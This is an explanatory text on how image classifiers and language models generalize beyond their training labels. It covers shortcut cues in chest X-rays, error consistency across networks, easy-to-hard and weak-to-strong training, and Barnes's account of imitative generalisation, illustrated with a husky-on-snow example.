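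Mount Sinai's metal marker appears on X-rays taken there whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and it is missing when a pneumonia patient is X-rayed in Indiana. The marker predicted pneumonia only because more of the X-rays collected at Mount Sinai showed the disease. A developer could confirm this by comparing X-rays from one hospital at a time, or by painting over the marker and checking whether the network's answer changes.

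Some cues work on some kinds of new data but not others. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, whose images are recognisable. Severe disease is one reason for using the machine, so this cue should work at hospitals with the same practice and fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Similarly, a lead helps to identify a dog in photographs from places where owners use leads.

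The labels alone can't separate the two kinds of cue. A radiologist writing a report ignores the metal marker, and people labelling photographs don't notice the imagined fur pattern, but both the marker and the pattern predict the labels in the training data. When a classifier uses something that people overlook, as in the experiment with invisible pixel changes, that alone doesn't show whether it has found a sign of the object or a trace of the camera.

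The training data also seem to have more influence than the network's design on which cues it learns. Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two quite different networks that were both trained on ImageNet. They also compared the errors of ResNet-50 with those of a second ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of various artists.

| Altered pictures | Different designs, same training pictures | Same design, different training pictures |
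|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Pictures in the style of paintings | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Outlines | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The figures are error consistencies. In every row, the two designs trained on the same pictures made more similar errors than the two copies of one design, though the difference was small for silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. If so, a developer who wants a classifier to use different cues may have more success changing the pictures than changing the network. This also limits how much of a classifier's success one can credit to its built-in prior.

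### From easy questions to hard ones

Cunningham's dog classifier learns from easy photographs and has to work on hard ones. In 2024, Hase and colleagues studied whether language models can do the same. They gave models easy questions with correct answers, such as science questions for eight-year-olds, then tested them on hard ones, such as university-level science. The models often did about as well as models that had learned from hard questions.

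They also argue that easy examples can be better to train on even for someone who cares only about hard ones, because answers to hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes. Likewise, a labeller who recognises every dog in clear photographs but only half of those in blurred ones may help the classifier more by labelling only the clear photographs.

These models were pretrained, so they had probably already learned much of the university-level science, and the easy questions mainly showed them what kind of answer to give. Experts also knew the answers to the hard questions. The study therefore supports generalization from easy to hard questions within human knowledge, but it is less informative about signs that nobody knows.

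A model's ability to check answers may carry over to harder problems better than its ability to produce them. In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained models to score solutions to easier mathematics problems, then used the models' scores to choose solutions to harder ones. This improved results on the harder problems, even though people had supplied no guidance on them.

Moving to a different kind of data is riskier when the labels are poor. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues reported that when the data changed, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student less accurate than its weak supervisors. Results improved when training also estimated how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The trust functions described earlier were also worse at judging labels when the format of the questions changed.

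One likely reason is that errors become more systematic on unfamiliar data. A supervisor that has never seen a dog in a bathroom may give all such pictures the same wrong label, and then the student has no similar pictures with correct labels to learn from.

### Asking people to judge the assumptions

When the labelled examples fit two rules equally well, the network's prior determines which one it learns. Paul Christiano proposed that people should choose instead. Barnes (2021) describes a simplified version of his idea in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

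Her example is a classifier for dog breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new, unlabelled photographs stand on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labels, and so does "it's a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white". Training a network on these labels doesn't particularly favour the first rule. People prefer it, even if they have never heard of huskies, because they know that a breed's name refers to the dog and not to the ground.

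Imitative generalisation uses that preference in three steps.

1. A program searches for a set of written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the labels already in the data.
2. People follow the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs.
3. A classifier learns from those labels and handles the rest of the new photographs.

The classifier in the third step never meets a kind of picture that was missing from its training set, so its own prior matters much less. The search in the first step looks for the highest value of

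ln(prior probability of z) + the sum of ln(probability of each label, given its photograph and z).

People supply both kinds of probability. Nobody could judge millions of candidates, so models learn to predict people's judgements. People would usually say which of two sets of instructions is more plausible, because that is easier than giving a number.

In an invented example, both rules fit the labels equally well, so the second part of the score is −50 for each. People give the wolf rule a prior probability of one in a hundred and the snow rule one in a million. The natural logarithms of these priors are −4.6 and −13.8, so the wolf rule has the higher total score, −54.6 against −63.8.

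The evidence can still overturn people's preference. Suppose five more huskies are photographed on snow, in fog so thick that almost none of the dog is visible. For each photograph, the label "husky" has a probability of 10 per cent under the wolf rule and 99 per cent under the snow rule. Each photograph therefore favours the snow rule by ln(0.99/0.10) = 2.3, and all five add 11.5, more than the 9.2 that separated the two rules.

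In practice, a developer could give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. The method is meant for cases where no guide exists and the data are too extensive or complicated for people to work out the rules themselves.

Barnes describes it as a research proposal, with serious open problems. The hardest is how to write z. A program can't easily search through long texts, and much of what a vision network has learned may be impossible to put into words. An alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. People could then reject a network in which a part labelled "snow" activates the part labelled "husky" with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. But this works only if people can understand the network well enough to notice when the notes are wrong.

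OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images showing what individual parts of several vision networks respond to. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by exploring it. People can therefore learn at least some cues from a network and then judge whether those cues are features of the dog itself.

A more basic objection is that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities, even to fairly simple statements, and that this is a large part of why they need science. The reply is that science mostly adds data, and people still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data. No better prior is available than the considered judgement of people with help from AI systems. If those people think the network's prior is better than their own, they can use it.

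That reply works well for huskies on snow but is less convincing for Cunningham's case, in which the network succeeds because its prior is better than people's and it uses a sign they would not have thought of. If that sign fits the labelled photographs no better than ears and a muzzle do, people may reject it as implausible and so discard the cue that could have found the dogs they miss. They could accept the network's judgement instead, but they would need a reason to, such as its accuracy on blurred photographs for which somebody had recorded the right answer.
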